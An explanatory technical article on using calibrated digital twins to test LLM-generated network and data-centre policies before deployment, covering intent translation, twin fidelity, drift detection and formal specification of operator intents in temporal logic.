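# Digital twins as a pre-deployment check on AI-generated policies

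## Intents, policies and digital twins

A digital twin is a computational model of one particular running system, such as a phone network or a chemical plant, which takes in data from that system and changes as the system changes. Engineers use twins to plan extensions, train staff and trace faults. Operators can also test a new rule or setting on the twin first, and apply it to the live system only if the predicted result is acceptable. Researchers now propose this check for rules and settings that AI systems write, in particular large language models (LLMs), which produce text, including code and device configurations.

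A mobile network at night is a small example. Few people use their phones at three in the morning, so many cells (a cell is the area served by one set of antennas, together with its equipment) carry almost no traffic but still draw power. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large site draws about 780 watts when idle and about 450 when asleep, so a site that sleeps for six hours saves roughly two kilowatt-hours. While it sleeps, neighbouring cells have to serve its phones from further away, and may run short of capacity or give those phones a poor signal. The operator wants to save power without customers noticing.

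### From intent to policy

A base station cannot execute that wish. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which engineers usually cite as RFC 9315, provides terms for describing the gap between such a wish and instructions the station can execute. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published it for information only, not as a standard.

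Clemm and colleagues define intent as a set of goals and outcomes that a network should deliver, without specifying how. One of their examples is that VPN services (private connections across a shared network) should always have path protection, meaning a backup route. An order to set up a VPN from A to B over path P is not an intent by this definition, because it specifies how to deliver the connection.

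Clemm and colleagues define a policy as a set of rules that governs the choices in a system's behaviour. A rule usually names an event that triggers it, conditions that must hold, and actions that follow. For the protected VPN, one rule might move traffic to the backup route when the main route fails and the backup is up. Such a rule doesn't state the outcome the operator wants, so nobody can judge it without also knowing the intent. Clemm and colleagues separate device configuration from policy, but the distinction matters little for a pre-deployment check, because rules, settings and control actions all reach the live system and any of them can break it. "Policy" here covers all three.

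Intent translation turns an intent into policy. In the VPN case, it means working out a backup route for every connection and writing the settings that create it. In intent assurance, which follows, software compares the network's behaviour with the intent and, when they differ, corrects the behaviour or alerts someone. Suppose that months later a technician moves some traffic and leaves a main route and its backup on the same cable. No connection has failed, but the protection is gone, and assurance should detect the loss. Clemm and colleagues call this kind of change "intent drift".

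A digital twin is used between translation and assurance, when the policy exists but the network has not yet run it. RFC 9315 (Clemm et al.) says little about this stage, noting only that a system able to predict states could act before problems occur.

### Models, shadows and twins

The idea of a twin goes back to NASA's Apollo programme, whose engineers kept replica spacecraft on Earth to mirror the condition of the ones in flight. Michael Grieves introduced the digital version in a 2003 presentation, and people have used the term loosely ever since. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorted the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, and found that work on full twins was scarce.

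Fuller, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Twin*, distinguish digital models, shadows and twins by the direction of data flow. A digital model exchanges no data automatically with the real object, so a building's plans do not change when a builder moves a wall. In a digital shadow, data flow one way, from the object to its copy. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a modern car's digital dashboard, which tracks the car's speed and mileage but does not alter them. A digital twin, under this strict definition, exchanges data automatically in both directions, so a change to the copy also changes the object.

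The strict definition fits a pre-deployment check badly, because the check's purpose is to stop changes that the operator tries out in the copy from passing automatically into the live system. In *Aether*, a project of Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) test configuration changes in what they call a network digital twin, then leave the deployment decision to a human. By the data-flow test, that looks like a shadow. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) openly calls a shadow a "twin", on the ground that security concerns make it highly unlikely that the copy could ever control the real system.

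The check does need live data flowing from the network into the model. Without live data, a model can show what a policy would do to a similar network, but the operator has to know what it would do to this one tonight, with its current traffic and the antenna that broke last week. "Twin" therefore means a model of one running system that live data keep up to date, whether or not the model sends anything back to that system.

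The IRTF is preparing a document on this subject, *Network Digital Twin (NDT)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It defines a twin as a digital counterpart that captures a system's attributes, behaviour and interactions and receives continual updates on its performance, maintenance and health. It makes an exception for assessing some configuration changes, for which the twin can run as an isolated simulation without real-time data. This is convenient, but it carries a risk, because a twin without fresh data falls behind the network. This lag is called drift, meaning a change in the live system that the twin does not yet reflect. It differs from the intent drift of RFC 9315, where the network departs from the operator's goals.

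The current draft is version 13, dated 1 July 2026, and expires on 2 January 2027. It reflects the consensus of the IRTF's network management research group, whose last call for objections closed on 25 January 2026. According to the IRTF's *Shepherd writeup*, nobody opposed publication, but the Internet Research Steering Group, which approves such documents, had yet to review the draft. If the steering group approves it, the draft will become an informational RFC, like Clemm and colleagues', rather than a standard.

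### Why machine-written policies raise the need

Operators were checking changes long before LLMs, and Auge and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Someone documents the change, assesses its impact and writes a test plan. A change advisory board reviews these documents, engineers build and test the change, and the board reviews it again before it goes live. Two rounds of human review per change are tolerable when humans also write the configurations, but an LLM can draft them far faster than any board can read them.

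Some decisions also come too quickly for a board to review. The OpenTwin work concerns open radio networks, in which an operator combines equipment and control programs from several vendors. Programs at the faster level of control run in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second, and their decisions take effect within seconds. Developers typically have no access to the network their programs will act on, so no single party can vouch for an action from end to end.

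LLMs tend to write configurations that look right, with proper commands in the proper form. Auge and colleagues point out that common automation tools validate syntax and structure but not the effect of a change on the state of the network. *NetInspector* (2026) reports that LLMs lack a structured internal picture of a network's layout and state, which limits their reasoning about whether a policy is feasible or conflicts with another intent. If that is right, a syntax check will miss many of their errors.

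*NetInspector*'s remedy is a verifying agent that looks up facts in a live store of network state before it approves anything. A lookup can show whether two groups of users are on separate segments, but not how busy a cell will be after its neighbour goes to sleep, which has to be predicted. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, take a broader view, in which LLMs propose changes and separate machinery for verification and authorisation controls what executes. A digital twin is one candidate for part of that machinery.

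### The check in five steps

For the sleeping cells, the check runs as follows.

1. The operator states the intent. "Save energy at night without harming service" is too vague to test, so the operator adds limits. In the OpenTwin experiments, the limits were a load of at most 50% on any cell and a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR, the strength of the wanted signal against everything else the phone picks up) above −12 decibels. The states that respect both limits form the *safe region*.

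2. An AI system generates a policy, for instance a list of cells to put to sleep from midnight until six.

3. Software applies the policy to the twin while the network carries on undisturbed. This is a *what-if run*. OpenTwin uses a short calculation here: it moves the sleeping cell's traffic to the least busy neighbour still awake, increases that traffic somewhat because the transferred phones fall back to a less efficient way of sending data, and lowers their SINR by a fixed margin. The result is the *predicted state*.

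4. Software compares the predicted state with the intent. Suppose the neighbour stood at 30% load and the transferred traffic adds 15 points. At 45% the neighbour stays inside the limit. Had the traffic added 25 points, it would not.

5. A *gate* releases or refuses the policy.

The gate makes a *false approval* when it releases a policy whose real outcome breaks the intent or leaves the safe region, which here means dropped calls or slow connections. It makes a *false rejection* when it refuses a policy that would have worked, which here means wasted electricity. Most operators would presumably accept many false rejections to avoid one false approval, but a gate that refuses every policy saves no energy.

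After a refusal, a system can try another policy. Zhou and colleagues describe an inner loop in which software proposes a solution, tries it in the twin, and repeats until it finds a satisfactory one. An outer loop then applies that solution to the real network. Even an approved action may not take effect. On their testbed, Zhang and colleagues found that a base station could report a control request as successful without applying the change. OpenTwin therefore ignores the base station's acknowledgment and confirms each approved action at the scheduler, the component that shares out radio capacity.

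### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A pass at step four shows that the policy matches the intent as written, inside the twin. An operator who takes the pass to mean that the policy is safe also assumes that the twin behaves like the real system and that the written intent captures what the operator wants.

A twin's *fidelity* is how closely its predictions agree with the live system on the quantities that matter to the decision. Only measurements from the live system can establish it. Suppose a storm disabled one of the neighbour's antennas an hour ago and the twin does not yet reflect the change. The twin predicts a load of 45%, but the real load climbs to 70%. The release is a false approval even though every comparison at step four was correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin can match every observed measurement and still provide no evidence of how often its verdict on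 a specific action is wrong. For example, a twin that tracks the network perfectly with all cells awake may never have been compared with the same network when three of them are asleep.

Improving the twin cannot fix a written intent that doesn't match what the operator wants. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe a safe region in which every *served* phone stays above a minimum SINR and every cell stays below a maximum load. Taken literally, this definition excludes phones that lose coverage altogether, because they are no longer served, so a policy that left a whole valley without coverage could pass.

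Clemm and colleagues expect an operator's opening statement to leave things implicit or imprecise, so they want the system to propose a refined version, ask about what it cannot deduce, and have the operator confirm the result. What-if runs could help, since an operator who sees a predicted coverage map may notice that the valley has no coverage. But someone has to look at the map, because a gate that tests only the written limits will not detect the gap.

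### Fixed policies and controllers that keep acting

The list of cells to sleep from midnight until six is a fixed policy, and so is a configuration file. Aether handles changes of this kind. Its AI agents read the intent behind a change, assess the likely impact, write a test plan, and run the tests on a copy of the network that includes the change. If the tests fail, the engineer revises the change and retests it. If they pass, a human decides whether to deploy it. The text that goes live is the same text that passed, but the network around it can still change, which is one reason assurance continues after deployment.

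OpenTwin's energy-saving program is a controller that monitors each phone's signal, hands the phone to a better neighbouring cell when the signal worsens, puts a cell to sleep once its last phone has left, and wakes sleeping cells from time to time. Its actions depend on network traffic, so an engineer who approves the program is not approving specific actions in advance.

One way to check a controller is to run it in the twin through many different nights before release, but this finds a problem only if one of those nights triggers it. The other is to keep the gate in place permanently and test each action just before it executes. Zhang and colleagues do the latter. Because a full simulation run takes minutes and the controller has a second at most, step three in their system is a quick calculation instead of a new simulation.

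The two kinds overlap, because a fixed file can contain a control loop. One line of configuration can hold either "sleep cells 4, 9 and 12 from midnight until six" or "sleep any cell whose load falls below 5%". The second rule will pick different cells every night, so an operator who tests it in the twin on one night's traffic sees only one of the many ways it can behave.

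## Building the twin and keeping it matched to the live system

A network twin needs four kinds of data: topology (which devices exist and how they connect), configuration (the settings on each device), measurements (load, delay, signal quality, faults) and demand (how much traffic users send, and between which points). It also needs a way to compute from this data what the network would do under a new policy. Zhou and colleagues separate these two parts into "basic models", which describe devices and links, and "functional models", which use that description to produce predictions or diagnoses.

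Aether stores the description as a graph. Each device has a node, and further layers hold its interfaces, routing, access lists (rules on which traffic may pass) and performance figures. Links between nodes record relationships, such as a route between two routers. Auge and colleagues convert each vendor's format into a common one, so the same check works on routers from different makers. Building a full graph for every copy of the network would take a lot of computing, so Aether builds only the layers a check needs and adds others on request.

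Topology and configuration are the easier parts of the twin to build and keep current, because they don't change often and devices can report them. In a multi-vendor trial at the test laboratory EANTC (2026), controllers from Cisco and ZTE built twins automatically from live equipment. Engineers then used the Cisco twin to predict the effects of adding nodes and links, losing a link, and changing a link's routing cost. When they made the same changes on the physical network, the routing matched the prediction each time. The tests covered which paths traffic would take, but not how long packets would wait along them.

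Measurements and demand change constantly. Liebsch, Stiemerling and Schark (2024), in *Challenge*, an internet draft about building such twins, warn that a twin may be unable to keep up if every change in every data connection flows into it. Reports from distant devices also arrive later than reports from nearby ones, so the twin may combine one router's current state with another's slightly older one. Vendors also differ in what they report. When Zhang and colleagues connected OpenTwin to a 5G software stack that shared no code with their simulator, the two sides had only four measurements in common. Even those four may not match exactly, because the reporting standard fixes the format of a measurement but lets each vendor decide how to calculate it.

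### From data to predictions

Auge and colleagues rank four ways of working out a network's behaviour. The ranking reflects their judgement of whole families of tools, not measurements.

| Method | Fidelity | Scale | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Low to medium | High | Covers routing but not traffic load |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Needs the topology from elsewhere |
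| Emulation | High | Low | Needs a lot of computing |
| Physical replica | Highest | Lowest | Limited scope |

A formal model turns the configuration into logical constraints, and a solver searches for any situation that violates a stated property, such as "these two offices can always reach each other". The great advantage of this method is that one query can cover many situations, such as all 4,950 ways for two links to fail at once in a network with 100 links. Other methods would need a separate run for each.

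The weakness is that somebody has to write the model. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with network engineers and their own experience at a large operator. They argue that few people use verification tools because hand-made models leave out features, contain errors and go out of date. Aether relies on Batfish, a tool of this kind, which Auge and colleagues had to extend to support several routing features and IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing.

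Even a model carefully built from the written standards can pick different routes from the live network, because router software doesn't always follow those standards. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) give an example in *Self-evolving network verifiers*. Under the standard, a router choosing between two otherwise equal routes first compares the identities of the routers where the routes originated, then the number of relay groups each route has passed through. FRRouting, an open-source router program, makes these comparisons in the opposite order.

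Protogeros and colleagues propose that an LLM coding agent should maintain the network model. Their software runs a configuration through a trusted reference, such as emulated routers, and checks whether the model allows the routes that the reference computed and rules out all others. Each failure goes to the agent, which edits the model and reruns all the earlier tests. The agent added three routing features to a 3,000-line tool this way, and each run cost $19 to $42. Once the code had passed, a second agent read it and wrote harder tests. In most runs the code failed some of these, so relying on the first set alone would have been misleading. For two of the three features the reference was Batfish, which is itself a hand-written model, so the two could agree and both still differ from real routers.

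Packet simulators also model traffic, stepping through events such as a packet arriving, waiting in a queue and leaving. They can therefore estimate delay and loss, which a routing model cannot. The extra detail does not guarantee accuracy. *RouteNet-Gauss* (2025) compared OMNeT++, an established packet simulator, with a hardware testbed and found that the simulated average delays did not overlap with the measured ones.

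The same work's remedy is a learned predictor, a machine-learning model trained on testbed measurements to estimate delay directly. It reproduced the distribution of delays that the simulator had missed. Auge and colleagues group such predictors with simulators, but a simulator gets a new situation wrong if its rules are wrong, while a learned predictor may have no sound basis for an estimate if its training data included nothing similar. This is a problem for a pre-deployment check, since a new policy may well create conditions the network has never been in. Zhou and colleagues list generalisation as something these models still need to improve.

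An emulator runs the actual router software in virtual machines or containers, so it reproduces vendor quirks and bugs that no modeller has noticed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend it in place of hand-made models. Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* that their operators used an emulator to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in a year. But each run covers one set of conditions, so a configuration that works with all links up may still fail when one breaks, and the emulator will reveal this only if someone runs that case too. An emulator also leaves out the hardware. Liebsch and colleagues note that their twin, built from virtual routers, does not reproduce the behaviour of physical ports or packet-forwarding chips.

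A physical replica includes real hardware, but engineers can vary only what they have in the laboratory. For one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues connected a real 5G transmitter to a commercial modem by cable, with an adjustable attenuator between them to weaken the signal. They could change little besides the attenuation, so they needed a simulator to study sixteen cells and their neighbours.

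A working twin can combine several methods. Aether checks whether all links accept the same packet size by looking up the values in its graph, while Batfish checks reachability and access lists. To check a promise about delay, software generates traffic flows from the demand data and passes them to a packet simulator if accuracy matters more, or to a learned predictor if scale does. Auge and colleagues plan to add emulation. The sleeping-cell example requires a method that includes traffic, because the check depends on how busy the neighbouring cells will be.

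### Snapshots and repeated checks

The live network keeps running while a proposed change is tested. Aether handles this with snapshots, which are copies of the network's state at one moment. Auge and colleagues borrow the procedure from Git, the version-control system programmers use to track code. The live network is the main branch. Each proposed change gets its own copy and joins the main branch after it passes the checks and a human approves it.

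Suppose an engineer is testing an edit to a router's access list when a colleague's edit to the same list goes live. The first engineer's tests passed on a copy of the network that is now out of date, so Aether applies the edit again to a fresh copy and repeats the checks that could be affected. To identify them, it computes a short digital fingerprint of every layer on every device. It retests the layers whose fingerprints have changed and any layers that depend on them. For example, routing may depend on access lists, so a new access list also triggers a new routing check.

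This saving depends on the list of dependencies being complete. If two layers affect each other and nobody has recorded it, changes that each pass when tested alone can still fail when combined. Liebsch and colleagues raise a related problem. When several people use one twin at once, somebody has to detect conflicting changes and merge them sensibly.

Fingerprints suit configuration, which changes in distinct steps, but not traffic, which varies from second to second. If any difference in load required a new check, no check would ever finish. For load, the operator needs statistics to tell when the live system has moved far enough from the twin to matter.

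Liebsch and colleagues distinguish a "static test system", which engineers rebuild from a snapshot whenever they need it, from a "live reacting system", which follows the network continuously. They built the static kind first because it is much simpler, and it may be enough for a configuration change. OpenTwin is closer to the live kind. Its controller acts within a second, so the twin has to be ready before anyone queries it.

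### Inferring a twin from measurements

Most twins of radio networks start from a site model that engineers build by hand. Zhang and colleagues instead look for simulator settings that would have produced the measurements base stations already report.

They first ran a packet-level simulator 300 times with different settings, then trained a set of decision trees to infer the settings from the resulting measurements. Given live measurements, the trees estimate quantities such as bandwidth, packet size, the distance between sites and the speed at which phones move. A small neural network estimates two further settings, the reporting interval and the handover mode, because their effects show up in the order of measurements over time and not in their averages.

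The trees were trained only on simulated networks, so their initial estimate of the settings needs to be tested against the live one. OpenTwin runs the simulator with that estimate and with variations on it, compares each result with the live measurements, and keeps the closest match. Every run uses the same random seed, so that chance differences between runs aren't mistaken for better settings. The search stops improving after about twenty runs. On Zhang and colleagues' held-out test cases, it cut the gap between twin and measurements from 18.9% to 10.3%. The starting estimate matters a good deal, since the same search could not get the gap below 40.5% when it started from the middle of each setting's range.

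### Correcting the output while the twin runs

A gap of 10% is too large when a decision depends on whether a cell's load is 48% or 52%. OpenTwin therefore also corrects the simulator's output, a step called calibration. It compares each new live measurement with the twin's value and uses the difference to adjust the next estimate.

Two correction methods run in parallel. The first fits a weighted sum of the twin's current and recent outputs to the live value, giving older data less weight. Zhang and colleagues set the forgetting factor to 0.99 per step, so a reading loses half its weight after about 69 steps. This method works well while traffic changes slowly. The second is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings. It models the live value as the twin's value times a scale factor plus an offset, allows both the factor and the offset to change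 over time, and adapts faster after a sudden jump.

OpenTwin blends the two estimates and gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate lately. Neither weight can fall to zero, so a method that has been inaccurate for an hour can regain weight quickly when conditions change. In twelve test runs, half of them with a deliberate change in the network, the blend had an average error of 5.9%, compared with 8.7% for the Kalman filter alone and 10.6% for the other method alone.

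Zhang and colleagues tested the whole construction at seven deployment sizes, from 4 cells with 4 phones up to 16 cells with 16 phones. With inferred settings alone, the median error in the reported measurements ranged from 14.4% to 34.9%. After calibration it ranged from 2.7% to 6.5%, and it did not grow steadily with the size of the network. Two runs of the simulator with identical settings but different random seeds differ by about as much, so little correctable error remained.

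Part of this evaluation used a second run of the same simulator in place of a real network, which makes the task easier because both sides follow the same rules. A harder test used the separate 5G software stack, with only the radio channel simulated. In twelve steady runs, the average error on the four shared measurements was between 0.2% and 4.9%. In eight runs where the traffic changed midway, it was between 10% and 20%. One run in which a cell went idle inflated the second range, because a small absolute error is a large percentage error when the true value is near zero.

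All of these errors measure how well the twin follows the network from one report to the next. In the simulated tests, a general-purpose forecasting model not trained on this data was as accurate as the calibrated twin. So it seems that a system can score well on this measure without representing how cells and phones affect each other, and a what-if run needs that representation.

### Detecting drift

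Calibration handles gradual change. After a larger change, such as a new traffic pattern or a reconfigured cell, the simulator's settings may no longer explain the measurements, and OpenTwin has to run inference again to rebuild the twin. The twin is not fully available during the rebuild, so OpenTwin should rebuild it only when there is good reason.

An alarm that goes off whenever the error exceeds a threshold is prone to false alarms, because the software checks the error after every report. Even if a single check has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over thousands of checks is much larger.

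OpenTwin tests for drift with a statistic called an e-process, which stays valid however often anyone inspects it. It works like the account of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, at each report, that the twin has drifted. The odds are set so that, if there is no drift, the account doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. If the account does reach 1,000, drift is the better explanation.

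The calculation begins with a deviation score *s*, the weighted average percentage error across the measurements. Software converts it into *z*, the number of standard deviations above its normal level. In OpenTwin's tests the normal level was about 2.8% and the standard deviation about 1.4 points, so a score of 5.7% gives *z* = 2. For a suspected shift of size δ, each new report multiplies the account by

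exp(δ*z* − δ²/2).

With δ = 1, a normal reading (*z* = 0) multiplies the account by 0.61, and a reading of *z* = 2 multiplies it by 4.5. Five consecutive readings of *z* = 2 raise the account from 1 to about 1,800, past the alarm threshold of 1,000. Nobody knows in advance how large a drift will be, so OpenTwin divides the starting money among several values of δ and adds up the accounts.

Zhang and colleagues compared this detector with a conventional test, allowing each a 5% chance of a false alarm over 5,000 reports without drift. The conventional test stayed within that limit, at 4.8%, when it was checked only once, at the end. When checked after every report, it raised a false alarm in 51% of cases, compared with 2.3% for OpenTwin's detector. The drawback is some delay when drift is small. In simulations with a stricter false-alarm limit of one in a thousand, the detector needed about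 69 reports to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and between two and three reports for a shift of three standard deviations.

On the separate 5G stack, Zhang and colleagues scripted eight traffic changes. Reports arrived once per second, and the detector caught five of the changes one report after they began. It also caught an unplanned failure of the traffic generator. The other three scripted changes raised no alarm. One came during a rebuild, and calibration absorbed the other two. The twin did not match the live system for 16% to 19% of the time, including the time taken to detect changes and rebuild.

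The guarantee against false alarms assumes that large upward jumps in the error are rare while the twin still matches. Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption on a public data trace. A more basic limit is that the detector can catch only changes that affect the measurements. If someone changes the rule for handing phones from one cell to another on a night when no phone moves between cells, the measurements stay the same and the account stays low.

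### Settings that measurements cannot identify

As the search for better simulator settings improved the match to live measurements, only about four of the eleven numerical settings moved towards their true values, and the rest moved away. Zhang and colleagues could see this because they knew the true settings in these tests, which an operator normally wouldn't.

Many combinations of settings produce the same measurements, so the search can offset an error in one setting with an error in another. Some settings are easier to estimate from the measurements than others. The decision trees estimated packet size with an average error of 4% and bandwidth with an average error of 11%, but the average error was 86% for the phones' minimum speed and 147% for buffer size, the amount of data a cell can hold in its queue.

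Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a setting may not affect the measurements. First, the system may never apply the rule that uses it. The handover margin, for instance, determines how much better a neighbouring cell's signal must be before a phone moves to it, so it has no effect in operating modes that never make the comparison. Second, the traffic may not load the system enough for the setting to matter. In their tests the queues stayed well below their maximum, so doubling the buffer size would not have changed the measurements.

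An error in a dormant setting hardly matters for monitoring, but it can matter a lot for a pre-deployment check, because a new policy may activate that setting. When a policy puts a cell to sleep, for example, the cell's phones have to move to a neighbour, and the handover rules start to affect performance. The neighbour's queue may also fill for the first time, and its buffer size then affects how many packets it drops. A twin with the wrong buffer size can therefore be accurate every night until the new policy starts.

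Calibrating a twin against live readings does not ensure that it will predict a new policy's effects correctly, and may hide its errors. Suppose the twin puts a cell's load at 20% and the live reading is 22%. Adding two points or multiplying by 1.1 would correct the twin equally well while the load stays near 20%, so past accuracy can't show which correction to use. Now suppose an AI system proposes putting a neighbouring cell to sleep, and the uncorrected twin predicts that the first cell's load will rise to 47%. Adding two points gives 49%, which is within the 50% limit, but multiplying by 1.1 gives 51.7%, which exceeds it.

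One remedy is to experiment on the live system. If the operator lets the load vary, or puts one cell to sleep at a quiet hour, the data will distinguish some of the settings that can't be told apart in ordinary operation. These experiments take time and carry some of the risk that the twin is meant to avoid, though a small trial at three in the morning is presumably tolerable.

Zhang and colleagues instead use a method that does not rely on the settings being right. For a single action, OpenTwin uses the short load-transfer calculation from the sleeping-cells example, and its release rule includes a margin based on the errors in earlier predictions. In the experiment with the cable and attenuator, the twin's estimate of the attenuation was off by 5.8 decibels, nearly a factor of four in signal power, but the gate did not use that estimate, and the action it approved restored the connection's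 speed. However, the short calculation assumes that phones move to the least busy neighbour, which has not been tested. Real phones move to a cell depending on the signal and the handover rules, and that cell may not be the least busy one.

### A cooling twin built from physics

Data-centre cooling allows a different approach, because the laws of heat and flow are well known and manufacturers publish figures for their equipment. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), a separate team from OpenTwin's, built a twin of a real data centre's cooling system to train and test AI controllers.

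They combined physical and learned models because each has a drawback alone. A detailed physical simulation of airflow is too slow for real-time control. A purely learned model is fast but needs a lot of data and predicts poorly outside the conditions in its training data. Data centres are especially hard to model from data because operators keep them within a narrow band of safe conditions, so the records contain little else.

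The team started from the building's layout and modelled each component (chillers, pumps, cooling towers and fans) from the manufacturer's specifications. They combined these models in EnergyPlus, a widely used building energy simulator. Then they varied the chilled-water temperature, air temperature and fan speeds in the simulation, and trained a small, fast model to reproduce the results. They used this model to help adjust the twin to the plant's historical data. In its general form, this step looks for the parameter values that minimise the sum of squared differences between measured and predicted values. The design also provides for repeating the adjustment as new sensor data arrive, so that the twin can stay matched to the equipment as it ages.

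After calibration, the average error was 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water, 1.1% for the chillers' power use and 2.9% for the power use of the chilled-water pumps. These errors are smaller than OpenTwin's, but the comparison would be unfair to OpenTwin because water temperature in a large cooling system changes over minutes, while radio load can change in a second.

The more useful difference is what each twin can rely on when a policy moves the system into new conditions. OpenTwin's calibration is a statistical correction with no physical content. In the cooling twin, energy balance still holds at water temperatures the plant has never used, and a pump's specification covers speeds at which the operator has never run it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues argue from this that physical constraints greatly reduce the worst-case error, but they do not measure the reduction.

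Basing the twin on physics doesn't remove the problem of hidden settings. A partly clogged heat exchanger and a slightly weak pump might produce much the same temperatures in normal operation, so a twin fitted to historical data could attribute the effect to the wrong one. The small errors above measure that historical fit. The team has so far tested the AI controllers only inside the twin, where one consistently set the chilled water colder than the conventional strategy did. If the plant's records include few hours with water that cold, the prediction depends on the component models being right at that temperature, and someone would have to run the real plant there to check.

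## Turning a stated intent into tests

A what-if run returns numbers, such as a load of 46% on cell 7 at 3:10. The intent "save energy at night without harming service" contains no number to compare them with. Someone first has to choose which quantities measure service, what their limits are, which cells and phones the limits cover, and during which hours they apply.

In *ONDT* (2026), an AI-driven program that switched off cells in a digital twin cut energy use by about 35%, while "throughput outage" (roughly, how often users fall short of their target speed) rose by three to four percentage points. Whether that counts as harming service depends on how much extra outage the operator will accept.

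"Good signal" is just as open to interpretation. OpenTwin's limit uses SINR, which accounts for interference. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) describes a switch-off rule that uses only received power, with a floor of −110 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt). A phone between two strong antennas could pass the power test and fail the SINR test. Both systems limit the neighbour's load to 50%, but OpenTwin checks its predicted load after the transfer, while the 2025 paper's rule checks its load before the transfer. A neighbour at 45% would satisfy the 2025 rule even if the extra traffic took it to 70%.

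An intent can include vague words that a test must define. Clemm and colleagues give the example of a request for diagnostic data whenever "significant" fluctuations in latency occur, and they point out that it leaves "significant" undefined.

### The sleeping cells in logic

Suppose the operator settles on the following. From 01:00 to 05:00, no active cell may exceed 50% load, every served phone must have an SINR above −12 decibels, the network must use less energy than usual, and nothing may change except which cells are asleep. In plain logic:

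```
∀t ∈ T, ∀c ∈ awake(t):    load(c, t) ≤ 50%
∀t ∈ T, ∀u ∈ served(t):   SINR(u, t) > −12 dB
energy over T < usual energy over T
∀k ∉ K:                   after(k) = before(k)
```

*T* is the period from 01:00 to 05:00, ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "in", and ∉ means "not in". *K* is the list of settings that the policy may change, here the on/off states of the cells. The top line means that at every time in the period, every awake cell has a load of at most 50%.

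The test on settings needs no simulation, because software can compare the configuration before and after. For the energy test, the operator must first define "usual" energy use. Zhang and colleagues measure savings against a network that keeps every cell awake. This baseline suits a twin, since the operator can simulate the same night once with the policy and once with every cell awake. Last month's average would be a worse baseline, because on a quiet holiday the network might use less energy than average even if the policy did nothing.

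The signal test still leaves out phones that lose coverage altogether. The operator could fix this by also requiring the network to serve at least as many phones as it would with all cells awake.

Engineers often write requirements of this kind in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that vary over time. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give a compact grammar for it, in which basic statements compare a quantity with a limit and a few operators combine them. If the record of the simulated night starts at midnight, the four tests become:

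```
G[01:00, 05:00] (L ≤ 50 ∧ Q > −12 ∧ D = 0)  ∧  G[05:00, 05:00] (E < E₀)
```

G means "always" (from "globally"), and the brackets after it give the interval. ∧ means "and". This grammar has no way to write "for every cell", so *L* is the highest load on any awake cell and *Q* is the lowest SINR of any served phone. If the worst value is within the limit, so are the rest. *D* counts the settings outside *K* that differ from their earlier values. *E* is the energy used since 01:00, and *E*₀ is the same total with every cell awake. The energy test applies only at 05:00, when the total is complete.

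Writing the tests out like this also exposes what they omit. They end at 05:00, so a policy that never woke the cells would pass. The operator F, "eventually", can fix that. In a network of sixteen cells, with *A* the number awake,

```
F[05:00, 05:10] (A = 16)
```

requires all sixteen to be awake at some moment in those ten minutes. Operators can also be nested. A strict "always" refuses a policy for one bad reading, but an operator who tolerates short peaks could write

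```
G[01:00, 04:55] F[0 min, 5 min] (L ≤ 50)
```

which means that, at every moment, the load is within the limit now or will be within five minutes.

The grammar's remaining operators are ¬ ("not") and U ("until"). Suppose *S* is 1 while cell 4 is on, and *N* is the number of phones it serves. Then (*S* = 1) U[01:00, 01:30] (*N* = 0) requires cell 4 to stay on until its last phone has left, which must happen between 01:00 and 01:30. G φ ("always φ") is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, or "at no time not φ".

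Ye and colleagues define all of this over a list of samples, so with one sample a minute, a ten-second overload between two samples would go unnoticed.

### Valid format, wrong meaning

Few operators write STL, so researchers use LLMs to translate intents into it. A common safeguard is to require the LLM's output to follow a structured format. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, propose having the LLM fill in a fixed set of fields, which software checks against a schema (a description of the fields and what each may contain). If the output doesn't fit, the software prompts the LLM to correct it. For the sleeping cells, a schema could require a quantity, a limit with its unit, a list of cells, and start and end times. It would reject a load limit with no hours attached but accept a limit of 5% where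 the operator wanted 50%.

Ye and colleagues remove one source of such errors by having ordinary software do the arithmetic instead of the LLM. The software converts "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The LLM then writes the formula as a tree in JSON, a standard data format, so that misplaced brackets can't change its meaning.

Translation was still unreliable. When people judged 100 of the English translations by meaning, they accepted 53% from the team's small, specially trained model, 53% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% from DeepSeek-V4. Claude had scored only 26% in an automatic comparison with reference formulas, so some of the apparent failures in such benchmarks are correct formulas written differently from the references. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 and may do better.

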